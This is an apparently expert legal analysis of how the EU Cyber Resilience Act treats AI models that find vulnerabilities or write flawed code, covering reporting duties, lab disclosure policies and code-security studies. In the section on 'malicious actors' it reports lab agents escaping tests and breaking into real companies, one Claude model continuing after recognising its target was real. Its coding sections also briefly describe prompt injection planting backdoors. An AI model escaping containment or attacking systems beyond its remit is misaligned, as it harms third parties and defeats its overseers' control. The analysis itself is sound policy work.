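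### A model that finds flaws as intended

In the scanning case, a consultant's AI tool finds a zero-day in a router. The tool has worked as its maker designed it to, and nobody has exploited a weakness in the tool. This would still be true if the consultant were a criminal who planned to use the zero-day.

A model's ability to find flaws is probably not itself a "susceptibility" that criminals exploit. If it were, selling the model in a covered product would be unlawful, because manufacturers may not release products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and a provider that advertises its model's hacking skill can hardly deny knowing about it. Selling the conventional scanning tools that security firms have used for years would also be unlawful. Yet Part II of Annex I requires every manufacturer to test its products effectively and regularly, which is much harder without tools that find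 flaws.

The consequences of the model's skill under the Act fall on the router's maker. Whether a flaw is exploitable depends on what an adversary can do in practice, so a flaw that only a few experts could use may become exploitable once a cheap model can write the exploit. Attacks also become more likely, which increases the risk as the Act defines it. The router's maker has to update its risk assessment as appropriate during the support period and may need to strengthen the router's protection as a result.

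### Provisions that could reach further

#### Harm to other people's services

One of the thirteen properties in Annex I directly protects outsiders by requiring products to minimise the harm that they or connected devices do to the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. One example is a security camera that attackers take over and use to flood a website with traffic. The wording also covers an agent that scans a company's network so aggressively that its servers crash, even if nobody has hijacked the agent.

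This is the best argument that Annex I limits what an AI product may do to others, but it covers only part of the problem. The requirement concerns availability, so it could apply when an agent locks a hospital's records but not when it only copies them. It also concerns harm by the product or by connected devices, which fits an agent that carries out an attack itself much better than a model that writes an exploit for a person to run later. The provider can reply that the user caused the harm, as with any program that can send network traffic. Even if that reply failed, the duty is only to minimise the harm. That might require speed limits or a confirmation step before disruptive commands, but it would be hard to argue that it requires making the model worse at finding flaws.

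#### Foreseeable use by criminals

The risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as the intended purpose. The Act defines foreseeable use as use likely to result from foreseeable human behaviour, and the definition does not exclude crime. Criminal use of hacking models is easy to foresee, and AI developers test their models for this reason.

The European Commission's staff read the term more narrowly. They rely on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, which refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". They also advise manufacturers to put themselves in the position of the average user, who in the case of a coding agent is not an attacker. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse separately, and the article on risk assessment does not mention it. However, that article sets out what the assessment must contain "at least",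 which leaves some room for the wider view.

Even the wider view would change little, because a provider that had to consider criminal use would have to act on it only if another rule required that. Apart from the property about other people's services, the only candidate in Annex I is the general duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Annex II requires the manufacturer to disclose in the instructions for users any foreseeable misuse that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. This can help a customer who might connect a device to an unsafe network, but it doesn't protect a hospital from a customer who uses the product to attack it.

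#### The list of important products

The Act imposes stricter checks on a list of "important" products, such as password managers, operating systems and firewalls. One criterion for listing is a function that could "disrupt, control or cause damage to a large number of other products" through direct manipulation. An autonomous hacking agent arguably has such a function, but the list has no category for these agents. The Commission can add one.

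Adding them would have a limited effect. The extra rules for important products concern how a manufacturer proves that it complies, in some cases by having an outside body check the product. The security requirements would stay the same. The outside body would examine whether the agent was well protected against attackers, so an agent could pass even if it were excellent at attacking others.

#### Products that comply but remain dangerous

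Article 57 goes furthest. It applies when a national authority has evaluated a product and found that it complies with the Act but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk, meaning that its technical characteristics make an incident with severe effects highly likely. The product must also pose a risk to people's health or safety, to fundamental rights, to the services of essential organisations under the NIS2 Directive, or to another public interest. The authority must then require appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the product from the market or recalling it. The Commission reviews the decision and, in exceptional circumstances, can itself impose EU-wide measures.

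None of these conditions requires the harm to come from a flaw in the product. An installed agent that could reliably break into hospitals and power companies would fit their wording, and an authority could ask its provider for stronger refusals or identity checks before considering withdrawal.

A provider could argue that most customers use the agent lawfully, so a severe incident may not be highly likely for the product as a whole. It could add that under Article 54 the authority evaluates the product against the Act's own requirements, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of insecure products. Measures must also be commensurate with the risk, and withdrawing the app might achieve little if criminals could use the same model through a browser, where the Act does not apply. Recalling an open-weight model would not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

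The provider would have a strong case if the product were a general-purpose coding agent with working safeguards, and a much weaker one if it were an agent sold to the public for breaking into networks, with no checks on buyers. Article 57 therefore gives authorities a real power, but it applies only when an authority chooses to investigate a particular product. It does not put providers under a standing duty to limit what their models can do.

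### High-risk AI systems and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act refers to AI most directly in Article 12, on products that the AI Act classes as high-risk. These are mainly AI systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. Skill at hacking is not a criterion. AI that controls safety in critical infrastructure can be high-risk, but recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A hospital's AI network scanner would not become high-risk on that ground.

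Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the security part of Article 15 if its manufacturer demonstrates the required level of protection in the EU declaration of conformity, its formal statement that the product complies. The manufacturer must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust. Normally it follows the AI Act's procedure for checking compliance, and the authorities that enforce the AI Act also supervise the product's security. If the Cyber Resilience Act lists the product as important or critical and the AI Act would let the manufacturer check its own compliance, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures apply to the security requirements instead.

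The link between the two laws saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. It covers protecting the AI system from attackers, including those who poison its data, but not what the system can do to others. It matters mostly to integrators, such as a firm that builds a model into recruitment software. The AI Act's separate rules for systemic-risk models deal more directly with a model's hacking ability.

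The Commission has yet to explain in full how the two laws fit together. *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it would prepare guidance and had set up a group of stakeholders and national authorities, due to first meet that November. *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (Interoperable Europe, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the Commission's AI Office was drafting guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside other EU laws. The Commission then published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, at about the time of an agreement in May. Finn (2026), of the law firm Arthur Cox, connects that agreement with a delay of up to two years in compliance deadlines.

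The July guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act did not settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, and the Commission does not appear to have published anything further on the question by early December 2026.

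## Who must report or fix a flaw that a model finds

Suppose a router's maker, the company that trained a model, and a consultant with no connection to either each use the model to find the same zero-day in the router. The Cyber Resilience Act gives the maker duties because the flaw is in its product. The other two have duties only if they build the flawed code into their own products. Otherwise, the Act does not require them to disclose the flaw.

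| Who finds the flaw | Duty under the Act now | Further duty from 11 December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer, scanning its own product | Report the flaw if attackers are using it | Fix it according to risk, avoid releasing products with known exploitable flaws, and tell suppliers about flaws in their components |
| The model provider, searching other companies' software | None | None, unless the flaw is in a component of the provider's own product |
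| An unrelated user of the model | None | None, unless the user makes a product containing the component |

### When a manufacturer knows about a flaw

The Act will prohibit manufacturers from releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but it does not define "known". Under the European Commission's March draft guidance, a manufacturer knows about an exploitable flaw once the flaw appears in the European vulnerability database or in the CVE List, the international catalogue that the US organisation MITRE maintains. A manufacturer may also know about a flaw because a researcher disclosed it privately, because its own testing found it, or because reliable media reported it prominently.

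A manufacturer that receives a report of a flaw has to check that the flaw is real and affects its product. The Commission accepts that this may take "a limited period of time". It sets no number of days, but it expects prompt investigation. That works for one report from one researcher, but a model can produce hundreds of findings overnight, and the draft does not address whether a manufacturer gets more time when it has more to check.

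Leaving the findings unread may not protect a manufacturer. Article 13(21) requires immediate corrective action from manufacturers who "know or have reason to believe" that a product does not comply. Several hundred unexamined findings from a tool that the manufacturer chose for its accuracy could well give it reason to believe this.

A real flaw may not be exploitable. European Commission staff give the example of a phone whose password check an attacker can skip only by tampering with the hardware, perhaps with a laser. In another of their examples, a router contains a library with a serious memory error, but the router never runs the faulty part. The router's maker may document the error and remove the library in the next regular release, without issuing a dedicated update.

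The ban on known exploitable flaws applies when the manufacturer places the product on the market. For downloadable software, the Commission's draft treats every copy of a version as reaching the market when the manufacturer first offers that version, and minor updates keep the original date. If someone finds a flaw a month later, the manufacturer can lawfully keep offering the software for download but must deal with the flaw. For a coding agent with weekly updates, the ban would apply only at the first release and after substantial modifications.

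When a flaw turns up just before a launch, the manufacturer decides whether it can still release the product securely, considering how severe the flaw is, how easily attackers could exploit it and how much harm they could do. *Product Risks Today* (2026), a commentary on the final guidance by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a manufacturer may have good reason to fix a flaw slightly later, for example if the later release would also fix other flaws. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's own appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons.

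The Commission can allow this flexibility because Annex I makes the ban depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment. A company that relies on this flexibility should record its reasons at the time, since an authority will probably review the decision only after something has gone wrong.

### Reporting an attack

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a "malicious actor" has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A zero-day that nobody has used in an attack does not meet this definition, even if a model has written a working exploit for it.

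Under the final guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that attackers are exploiting the flaw, according to Jones Day (2026). Orrick notes that the Commission wants "aware" to mean the same as it does in the EU's rules on reporting security incidents and personal data breaches. Those rules allow a short investigation before the deadline starts to run, if the organisation begins it promptly.

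A customer complaint starts the manufacturer's assessment, and the deadlines run from the point at which that assessment reaches reasonable certainty. Addleshaw Goddard warns that the deadlines run from the complaint or media report itself. This overstates the rule, but a manufacturer that ignores a complaint would have trouble defending the delay.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the online platform for these reports. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) set out the deadlines:

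- The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware.
- It sends a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours of becoming aware.
- It sends a final report within 14 days after a patch or other mitigation becomes available.

There is no fixed deadline for producing the patch. A manufacturer that needs six months to write one can send its final report two weeks after the patch is ready.

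The manufacturer sends the report to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. A manufacturer usually reports in the EU country where it makes most of its product security decisions. If it has no main establishment in the EU, which may be true of some American AI developers that sell coding agents there, it uses a fallback list that begins with the location of its authorised representative. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and if it does not do so in time, the CSIRT may inform them.

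The reporting duty does not require manufacturers to search for attacks. European Commission staff say a manufacturer might learn of an attack through telemetry, customers, government agencies or researchers, but need not monitor these sources to comply. The separate duty to test products regularly will put more pressure on manufacturers from December 2027. According to Orrick, repeating the same tests will not be enough, because manufacturers must review whether new threats call for updated ones. As models get better at finding flaws, makers of high-risk products will find it harder to justify never using a model.

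A manufacturer does not have to report exploitation that it knew about before the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, even if the attacks continue. But if it knew only about the flaw before that date and learned of an attack afterwards, it must report the attack.

### Flaws in other companies' components

Most software contains components that its maker got from someone else. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in such a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, which the Commission calls reporting upstream. The duty covers only flaws in the component itself, and only in the version the manufacturer uses. A flaw that arises from how the manufacturer connected the component to its own code is the manufacturer's responsibility.

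If the manufacturer writes a fix for the component, it must also share the fix and, where appropriate, provide it in a form that the maintainer can check and merge. The maintainer does not have to accept it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance adds that manufacturers should follow a maintainer's own procedures for receiving reports, and need not report a flaw if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it. They also need not report a flaw if the component has no maintainer or if they no longer depend on the maintainer for fixes.

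Suppose a router and a security camera contain the same library, and attackers use a flaw in the library to take over cameras. The camera's maker must report the attack to the authorities, and so must the library's maker if it placed the library on the market as a product. The router's maker does not have to report if the flaw cannot be exploited in the router, but from December 2027 it must still tell the library's maintainer about the flaw.

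Many maintainers are volunteers who give their code away, and the Act does not require them to fix it. Instead, each manufacturer that uses the code is responsible for its own product, so companies that have never been in contact with one another may need to fix the same flaw in a popular library across hundreds of products.

### A scan with 500 findings

Suppose a router maker scans its own software with a model, and the scan ends on a Monday with 500 unconfirmed findings. Forty will turn out to be real flaws, and attackers are already exploiting one of them.

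No reporting deadline starts on Monday, because the scan can show that a flaw exists, but evidence of an attack has to come from elsewhere, such as customers' logs or a security firm's research. The industry association SAFECode recommends first asking whether there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the product. For the router maker, this means comparing all 500 findings with its existing evidence of attacks before examining each in detail. If it checked them in numerical order instead, it might not reach an exploited flaw until number 412.

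On Wednesday, an engineer notices that finding 412, a flaw in the login page, would explain some strange logins customers have complained about. By 10 a.m. on Thursday, the company is reasonably certain that someone is attacking its routers. The early warning is due by 10 a.m. on Friday and the fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Sunday. If a patch is ready the following Wednesday, the final report is due two weeks after that.

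The company should write down when it became certain. The platform did not record this time when it opened, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). ENISA explained in October that the platform sets the deadline for the fuller notification 48 hours after the early warning, so a company that sends its warning two hours after becoming certain will see a deadline almost a day too early.

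The company may report the other 39 real flaws to the authorities but does not have to. Voluntary reports bring no additional legal obligations, according to the security firm Compass Security.

The company's duty to fix the flaws depends on when the router reached the market. If that was before 11 December 2027 and nobody has substantially modified the router since, the company could know about 40 real flaws, report one and fix none without breaching the Act.

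For a router that reaches the market after that date, the company has to deal with all 40 flaws without delay, in proportion to the risk. It might immediately patch a flaw that allows remote takeover, and advise customers to switch off a feature affected by a less serious one. If six of the flaws are in an open-source library, it must also tell the library's maintainer. The 460 false findings require no fix, but someone has to check them, and that is probably most of the work.

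### When the provider or a user finds the flaw

If Anthropic or OpenAI searches a router's software and finds the same flaw, the Act does not require it to tell the router's maker, the authorities or the public. The duties to report and repair depend on what a manufacturer knows about its own product, and for the seller of a coding agent, that product is only the agent.

The exception is that, from December 2027, if a provider's model finds a flaw in an open-source library that the provider also uses in its coding agent, the provider will have to tell the library's maintainer. Coding agents typically include many open-source libraries, so this may cover a fair number of findings, but it will not cover flaws in someone else's router or browser.

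A consultant's scan may leave a transcript on a provider's servers that describes a zero-day. Whether the provider "knows" about the flaw doesn't matter under the Act, because the provider has no duty that such knowledge could trigger. The transcript also doesn't make the router's maker aware of the flaw. If the maker runs the scan itself, it probably learns of the flaws when its own staff receive the results.

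The consultant has no duty under the Act either, though a contract with a client may impose one. A criminal who finds the flaw also has no duty under the Act, although exploiting it would break other laws. NIS2 requires organisations in critical sectors to report serious incidents on their own systems, which is different from reporting a flaw they find in someone else's product.

### Whether an escaped agent is a "malicious actor"

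A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital is still a malicious actor, so the maker of the product that let the criminal in must report the flaw once it is reasonably certain of the attack.

The case is harder when a lab's agent escapes a test and breaks into an unrelated company. The agent uses the company's system without permission, and there may be reliable evidence of every step. But the Act does not define "malicious actor", and it is doubtful that the agent or the lab is one. Malice normally requires an intention to do harm, and the lab did not want the break-in. The Act's duties and penalties are written for people and organisations, so reading "actor" to include a program would be a stretch.

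However, there is a good argument that a flaw exploited by an escaped agent must be reported. In recital 66, the legislators explained that authorities need these reports for an overview of exploited flaws. A flaw that an agent has used against a real company is as dangerous as one that a criminal has used. Recital 68 excludes flaws discovered without malicious intent, through good-faith testing meant to promote the security of "the system owner and its users". An escaped agent fits this exception poorly, because the lab was testing its model and not trying to protect the company whose system it entered. One of the Claude models also carried on after recognising that its target was real.

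The better reading of the wording is that a model's accidental escape is not active exploitation. However, a manufacturer seldom knows who is behind an attack when it first sees one. An intruder who enters customers' systems without permission looks malicious, and the manufacturer should report on that basis. But if the lab explains what happened before the manufacturer is reasonably certain that the attack was malicious, the manufacturer has a respectable argument that it need not warn the authorities or its users, even though it has better evidence than usual that the flaw works.

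A second ground for reporting may help, because manufacturers must also report severe incidents affecting the security of their products, and the definition does not mention malice. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, which implies that some reportable incidents have other causes. If an escaped agent got into the servers from which a router maker sends updates, the maker would probably have to report it whatever the lab intended. A break-in at a single customer is less clearly reportable, because the category is mainly aimed at incidents in the manufacturer's own development and update systems.

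In both situations, the Act does not require the lab to tell the manufacturer which flaw its agent used. The manufacturer may have no other way of finding out, since two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

### Voluntary reports and national policies

Anyone can report a flaw voluntarily under Article 15 of the Act, but ENISA's platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. ENISA asks people who are not manufacturers to contact their national CSIRT instead, and warns that the platform may mark their submissions as invalid.

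The NIS2 Directive requires each member state to designate a CSIRT as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator acts as an intermediary between the finder and the maker, and must accept anonymous reports. This helps a consultant who cannot get an answer from a router company, but the consultant does not have to contact anyone. The Act will also require manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and a contact address, but it will not oblige outsiders to use them.

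The details depend on national policies, which were mostly written for human researchers who find a few flaws at a time. In its July action plan, the European Commission asked member states to update these policies to address AI-enabled exploitation. It also wants a review of the international standards behind them. The plan does not propose any duty for those who find flaws.

### The labs' own policies

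The labs' own policies therefore contain the most detailed rules for flaws that the labs find themselves. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to examine. It does not cover flaws that customers find with Claude.

For flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch is released if that is sooner. For flaws reported before that date, the deadline is 90 days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic's target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside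 coordinator. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

Anthropic also commits to labeling reports that come from AI, generally having a person review them, and agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. The pacing commitment does not apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

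OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives the software maker more control over publication and OpenAI more discretion. A security engineer checks each finding before OpenAI sends it. OpenAI then keeps the finding private by default, usually publishes only with the maker's consent, and does not commit to a strict timetable. It may publish without consent if, for example, there is credible evidence of an attack, or the maker does not respond or is unlikely to act. It also reserves the right to inform public authorities.

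Neither policy creates a legal duty. Anthropic's sets out aims from which it may deviate, and OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract and confers no rights. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck criticised Anthropic because it had not disclosed ten findings within its 90-day deadline. Public criticism was the main sanction for missing these deadlines, and Anthropic has since published details of dozens of flaws.

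### How many flaws the labs report, and how many get fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The totals below cover the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
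| Findings that maintainers received, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but this rate may not hold for the 31,590 they did not review. The 94% also counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Of the findings maintainers received, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without an outside firm's check and may include false positives. The reported total fell between October and November because many findings turned out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

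Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise, since some of the flaws were reported too recently to have been fixed. But there is a long backlog at every stage. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and that it and its partners have confirmed many that they have not yet had the capacity to report.

Shorter deadlines will make more of the queue public. Once Anthropic publishes a flaw and it appears in the CVE List, the flaw is "known" to every manufacturer whose product contains the affected component. From December 2027, one publication by a lab could therefore change what many companies may lawfully release.

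### Whether finders should have a duty to report

Under current law, a small router maker that learns of an attack has 24 hours to warn the authorities, while an AI developer with thousands of confirmed flaws in other people's software can keep them secret indefinitely. One argument for requiring finders to report flaws is that this is an odd way to divide responsibility. Another is that secrecy offers less protection than it used to, because if one lab's model can find a flaw, a rival's model probably can too, and open-weight models may follow within months.

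A duty to report would also prevent contracts from determining who learns about a flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to early partners in its Project Glasswing programme under confidentiality terms, which it later loosened so that they could share findings more widely. According to Tech Brew, the partners had asked for the terms. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing, but they got it only because Anthropic agreed.

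The main practical objection is that maintainers cannot keep up with the reports they already receive. Anthropic reports that when it tested Claude on the Firefox browser, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed it in the time staff took to validate and submit the first flaw. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each one. Mozilla has a security team to sort through them, but a volunteer who maintains a small library does not. A legal deadline would encourage finders to protect themselves by sending unchecked findings quickly, and it could make Anthropic's practice of pacing its reports unlawful.

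Another objection is that a central database of reports would hold usable details of thousands of unpatched flaws, and an intruder who copied it could attack many products at once. ENISA's platform carries less of this risk today because it takes reports only of severe incidents and of flaws that attackers are already using. Even so, the Act lets a CSIRT delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, and ENISA may at first receive only part of it.

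A duty to tell only the maintainer would avoid most of this danger. Authorities could still check compliance through something like Anthropic's public ledger, which lists a code computed from the details of each finding. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match the code.

A duty to report flaws that customers find with a hosted model would also raise a confidentiality problem, because the provider would have to search its customers' conversations, including those of consultants working under contract and manufacturers testing unreleased products. If the duty covered only flaws that the provider knew about, providers would have a reason not to look. Either version would deal poorly with the scanning case, and a duty limited to searches that the provider runs itself would be easier to justify.

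Even that duty would do little about reported flaws that maintainers have not fixed. The Commission has concentrated on repair, with a planned pilot that matches open-source projects with sponsors who can offer staff or AI tools, and a competition to develop AI that helps security teams fix flaws. On current figures, repair is the better priority.

The case for a narrow duty is much stronger. Anyone with reliable evidence that a flaw has already been used in a break-in would have to tell the product's maker promptly. Such reports would be few enough not to overwhelm maintainers, and keeping quiet would mostly benefit the attacker. If legislators left out the word "malicious", the duty would also cover a lab whose own agent had escaped and used the flaw.

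## Who answers for flaws in code that a model writes

If someone attacks a software company's customers through a flaw in code that a model wrote, the company is responsible under the Cyber Resilience Act, just as it would be if one of its programmers had made the mistake. The model's provider has duties under the Act only for its own products, such as an installed coding agent.

### The company that ships the code

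The European Union's definition of a manufacturer covers a firm that has contractors develop its product, and it applies equally to a firm that uses a model to do so. The model cannot be a manufacturer, because only a person or an organisation can. The model's provider does not qualify either, because it does not sell the customer's program under its own name.

A company does not automatically break the law by shipping a flaw. If the product reached the market before 11 December 2027, the company may only have to report the attack and inform its users. For a newer product, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would not apply, because nobody knew about the flaw. An authority would look at whether the company had assessed the risks, how well it had tested the code and how quickly it fixed the flaw. Saying that a model wrote the code would not help the company and might suggest that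 nobody had reviewed it.

Warning customers that a program contains AI-written code would not help much either. SCHUTZWERK concludes from the final guidance that a vague disclaimer cannot pass an unresolved design problem to the customer, and such a warning is a vague disclaimer.

### Tool, component or service

A company can use a model to write its program, ship a model inside the program, or have the program call a model on another company's servers. The company is the program's manufacturer in all three cases, but its duties regarding the model differ.

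| The model is | Example | What the program's manufacturer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool | A model writes or tests the program's code | Make the code meet the same requirements as any other code |
| A component | The program contains a downloaded model | Exercise due diligence on the model and deal with its vulnerabilities |
| A service | The program sends requests to another company's hosted model | Exercise due diligence on the service and build safeguards into the program |

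#### Tools

In its March draft, the European Commission did not count development pipelines and security testing as part of the product. The same reasoning fits coding assistants, because a finished accounting program works without the model that wrote it.

Code that a company orders from a model, keeps and edits is better described as the company's own than as a third-party component. A company might argue that it is a third-party component, in the hope of owing only due diligence on it, since the Act defines a component as software or hardware "intended for integration into an electronic information system". But the European Commission treats components separately because a manufacturer cannot redesign them, and a company can rewrite any line that a model gives it.

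Libraries that a coding agent adds to a program are components, even if no person chose them. Agents can choose libraries that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama, Sakib and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, and 21.7% of those from open models. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of the invented names and wait for someone to install it.

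If an attacker hides instructions that make an installed agent write a backdoor into its user's code, the weakness is in the agent, and the agent's provider must deal with it as the manufacturer. An ordinary coding mistake by the agent is different, because the attacker exploits the customer's program and never touches the agent.

#### Components and services

When a phone maker ships a downloaded model for an offline voice assistant, the model becomes a component of the phone. The maker's duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole phone, including the model. If the model's developer has stopped maintaining it, the phone maker has to solve any problem itself, perhaps by replacing the model or limiting what it can access.

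A model hosted by another company is a third-party service, like the support chat in a bank's app. The European Commission uses the chat as an example of how to treat a service like a component. An attacker might use the chat to impersonate the bank, so the bank should isolate it from its core functions, control what data passes between them and check the content that comes back.

Some products have a model write code while they run. An accounting program might send a user's question to a hosted model, get back a database query and run it immediately. The program's developer cannot review that query before release because it does not exist yet. The developer has to build the protection into the program, for example by letting such queries read only the records that the user is already allowed to see.

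### Due diligence, and what to ask a model provider

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components so that those components do not compromise the product's security. In the draft, the European Commission explains that the manufacturer uses its risk assessment to work out what the product needs from the component, then verifies that the component provides it. The manufacturer can rely on the supplier's technical and security documents, and run its own tests where appropriate.

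Recital 34 of the Act suggests four checks, of which a manufacturer should make one or more, depending on the risk. Some of them work poorly for models:

- The manufacturer can look for the CE marking, which shows that a product complies with EU rules. A model that customers reach only through a programming interface is not a product under the Act and will not have one for this purpose.
- It can check the component's history of security updates. A new model version may improve some behaviour and worsen other behaviour, so frequent releases are weaker evidence for a model than for a library.
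- It can search public vulnerability databases. These suit specific flaws in specific versions, and a general tendency to follow hidden instructions is hard to record that way.
- It can carry out additional security tests. For a model this is probably the most useful check, because the manufacturer can test the model in the product where it will run.

For online services, the European Commission also accepts evidence that the provider meets its obligations under the NIS2 rules or under DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. It accepts European cybersecurity certificates and certification to the international security standards ISO/IEC 27001 or 27017 as well. This evidence shows how well a provider protects its servers and its customers' data, but not whether its model would follow an instruction hidden in a customer's invoice.

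An integrator should therefore also ask for the results of prompt injection tests, the exact model version it will get, and notice before that version changes. The Act does not require the provider of a hosted model to answer. The European Commission suggests that manufacturers write security guarantees into their service agreements, including assurances that the provider handles vulnerabilities adequately, but a small software firm has little bargaining power with a large AI company. If the answers are inadequate, the firm may have to strengthen its own safeguards or switch providers.

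Notice of changes matters because a provider can replace the model behind an interface without the integrator doing anything. Under the draft, even a major change to a third-party cloud service is not a substantial modification of the product that uses it, but the integrator may still need to revise its risk assessment and decide whether its safeguards are adequate for the new model.

### When an AI-made change creates a new manufacturer

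Under Article 22, anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies the result becomes its manufacturer. The European Commission applies this to whoever carries out the modification "or has the modification carried out". A reseller that tells a coding agent to add features to another company's program and sells the result is responsible for the change. The agent's provider is not, because it neither ordered the change nor supplies the modified program. A hospital that has an agent alter a program only for its own use does not become a manufacturer, because it does not supply the new version to anyone.

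Small changes can be substantial, because the test is their effect on risk. The draft's examples include a "remember me" option that stores login tokens on the user's device, creating a risk of theft that the original assessment did not cover, and a diagnostics feature that stores sensitive data unencrypted. A programmer could ask an agent for either in a single sentence. Larger additions may not be substantial if the manufacturer planned for them, as when a messaging app gains group chats that its original risk assessment covered.

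Security fixes are usually not substantial modifications, whoever writes them. The industry group Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes the final text for reducing the risk that routine fixes bring disproportionate compliance work, which matters more as models produce patches in large numbers. But some fixes do count as substantial. In an example from the draft guidance, a manufacturer fixes weak encryption by switching to a protocol that needs another company's key management service. The European Commission considers this substantial because it adds an outside dependency that nobody had assessed. By the same logic, an update that starts sending users' files to an outside model is probably substantial too.

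SCHUTZWERK advises manufacturers to check, before each release, which interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies have changed. A company whose agents make dozens of edits a day will need to check the combined result, because several harmless edits may together open a new route for attackers.

After a substantial modification, the manufacturer can reuse tests and documents for the parts that the change did not affect. For products already on sale before 11 December 2027, the draft guidance would have required the whole product to comply after a substantial modification, but the final guidance does not, according to Orrick. The draft says manufacturers of these older products must still be able to show an authority, on request, that their updates were not substantial. A company that lets agents edit such a product should keep a record of what they changed and why.

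### How often model-written code is flawed

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each task had secure and insecure solutions, and the instructions did not mention security. Veracode's scanner found a flaw in 45% of the results, and in 72% of those written in Java. Newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones. The tasks targeted four known types of flaw, so 45% is not an estimate of the flaw rate in ordinary code, and a scanner's finding does not prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Veracode also has a commercial interest in the result.

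In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler, Chibotaru and colleagues (2025) tested the security of model-written code by attacking it instead of relying on a scanner. They had models write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks, checked whether each program worked, and then ran real exploits against it. The best model produced working programs in 62% of tasks, and the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs. They tried only a limited set of attacks, so some of the others may also have been insecure.

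Coding agents, which can read a whole project and run its tests, still write insecure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of an agent's solutions worked, but only 10.5% were both working and secure. The study included only requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code, so the result is evidence that agents repeat human mistakes, not that they make more of them.

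*Lost at C*, a 2023 experiment by Sandoval, Pearce, Nys and colleagues, compared 58 students who wrote a program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. The students with the assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The experiment was small, and it tested one simple program with a model that is now very old.

Some models seemed to be improving by late 2025. Veracode's October update to its tests reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 models completed about 70% of the tasks securely, while leading models from other companies stayed close to the earlier average of 55%. All the models in these studies are at least a year old, and the studies measured code before any separate security review. A company can now have a much stronger model search its code for flaws before release, so the rates are a poor guide to what a careful company ships in December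 2026, though they are better evidence of what happens when a company ships a model's first answer.

### What the providers' terms promise

If a customer's data is stolen through a flaw in code that a model wrote, the software company is unlikely to recover its losses from the model's provider under the standard terms. The business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 made customers responsible for evaluating the model's output before relying on it, including through human review where appropriate. GitHub's terms for its Copilot assistant left users responsible for their code, including any suggestions they accepted.

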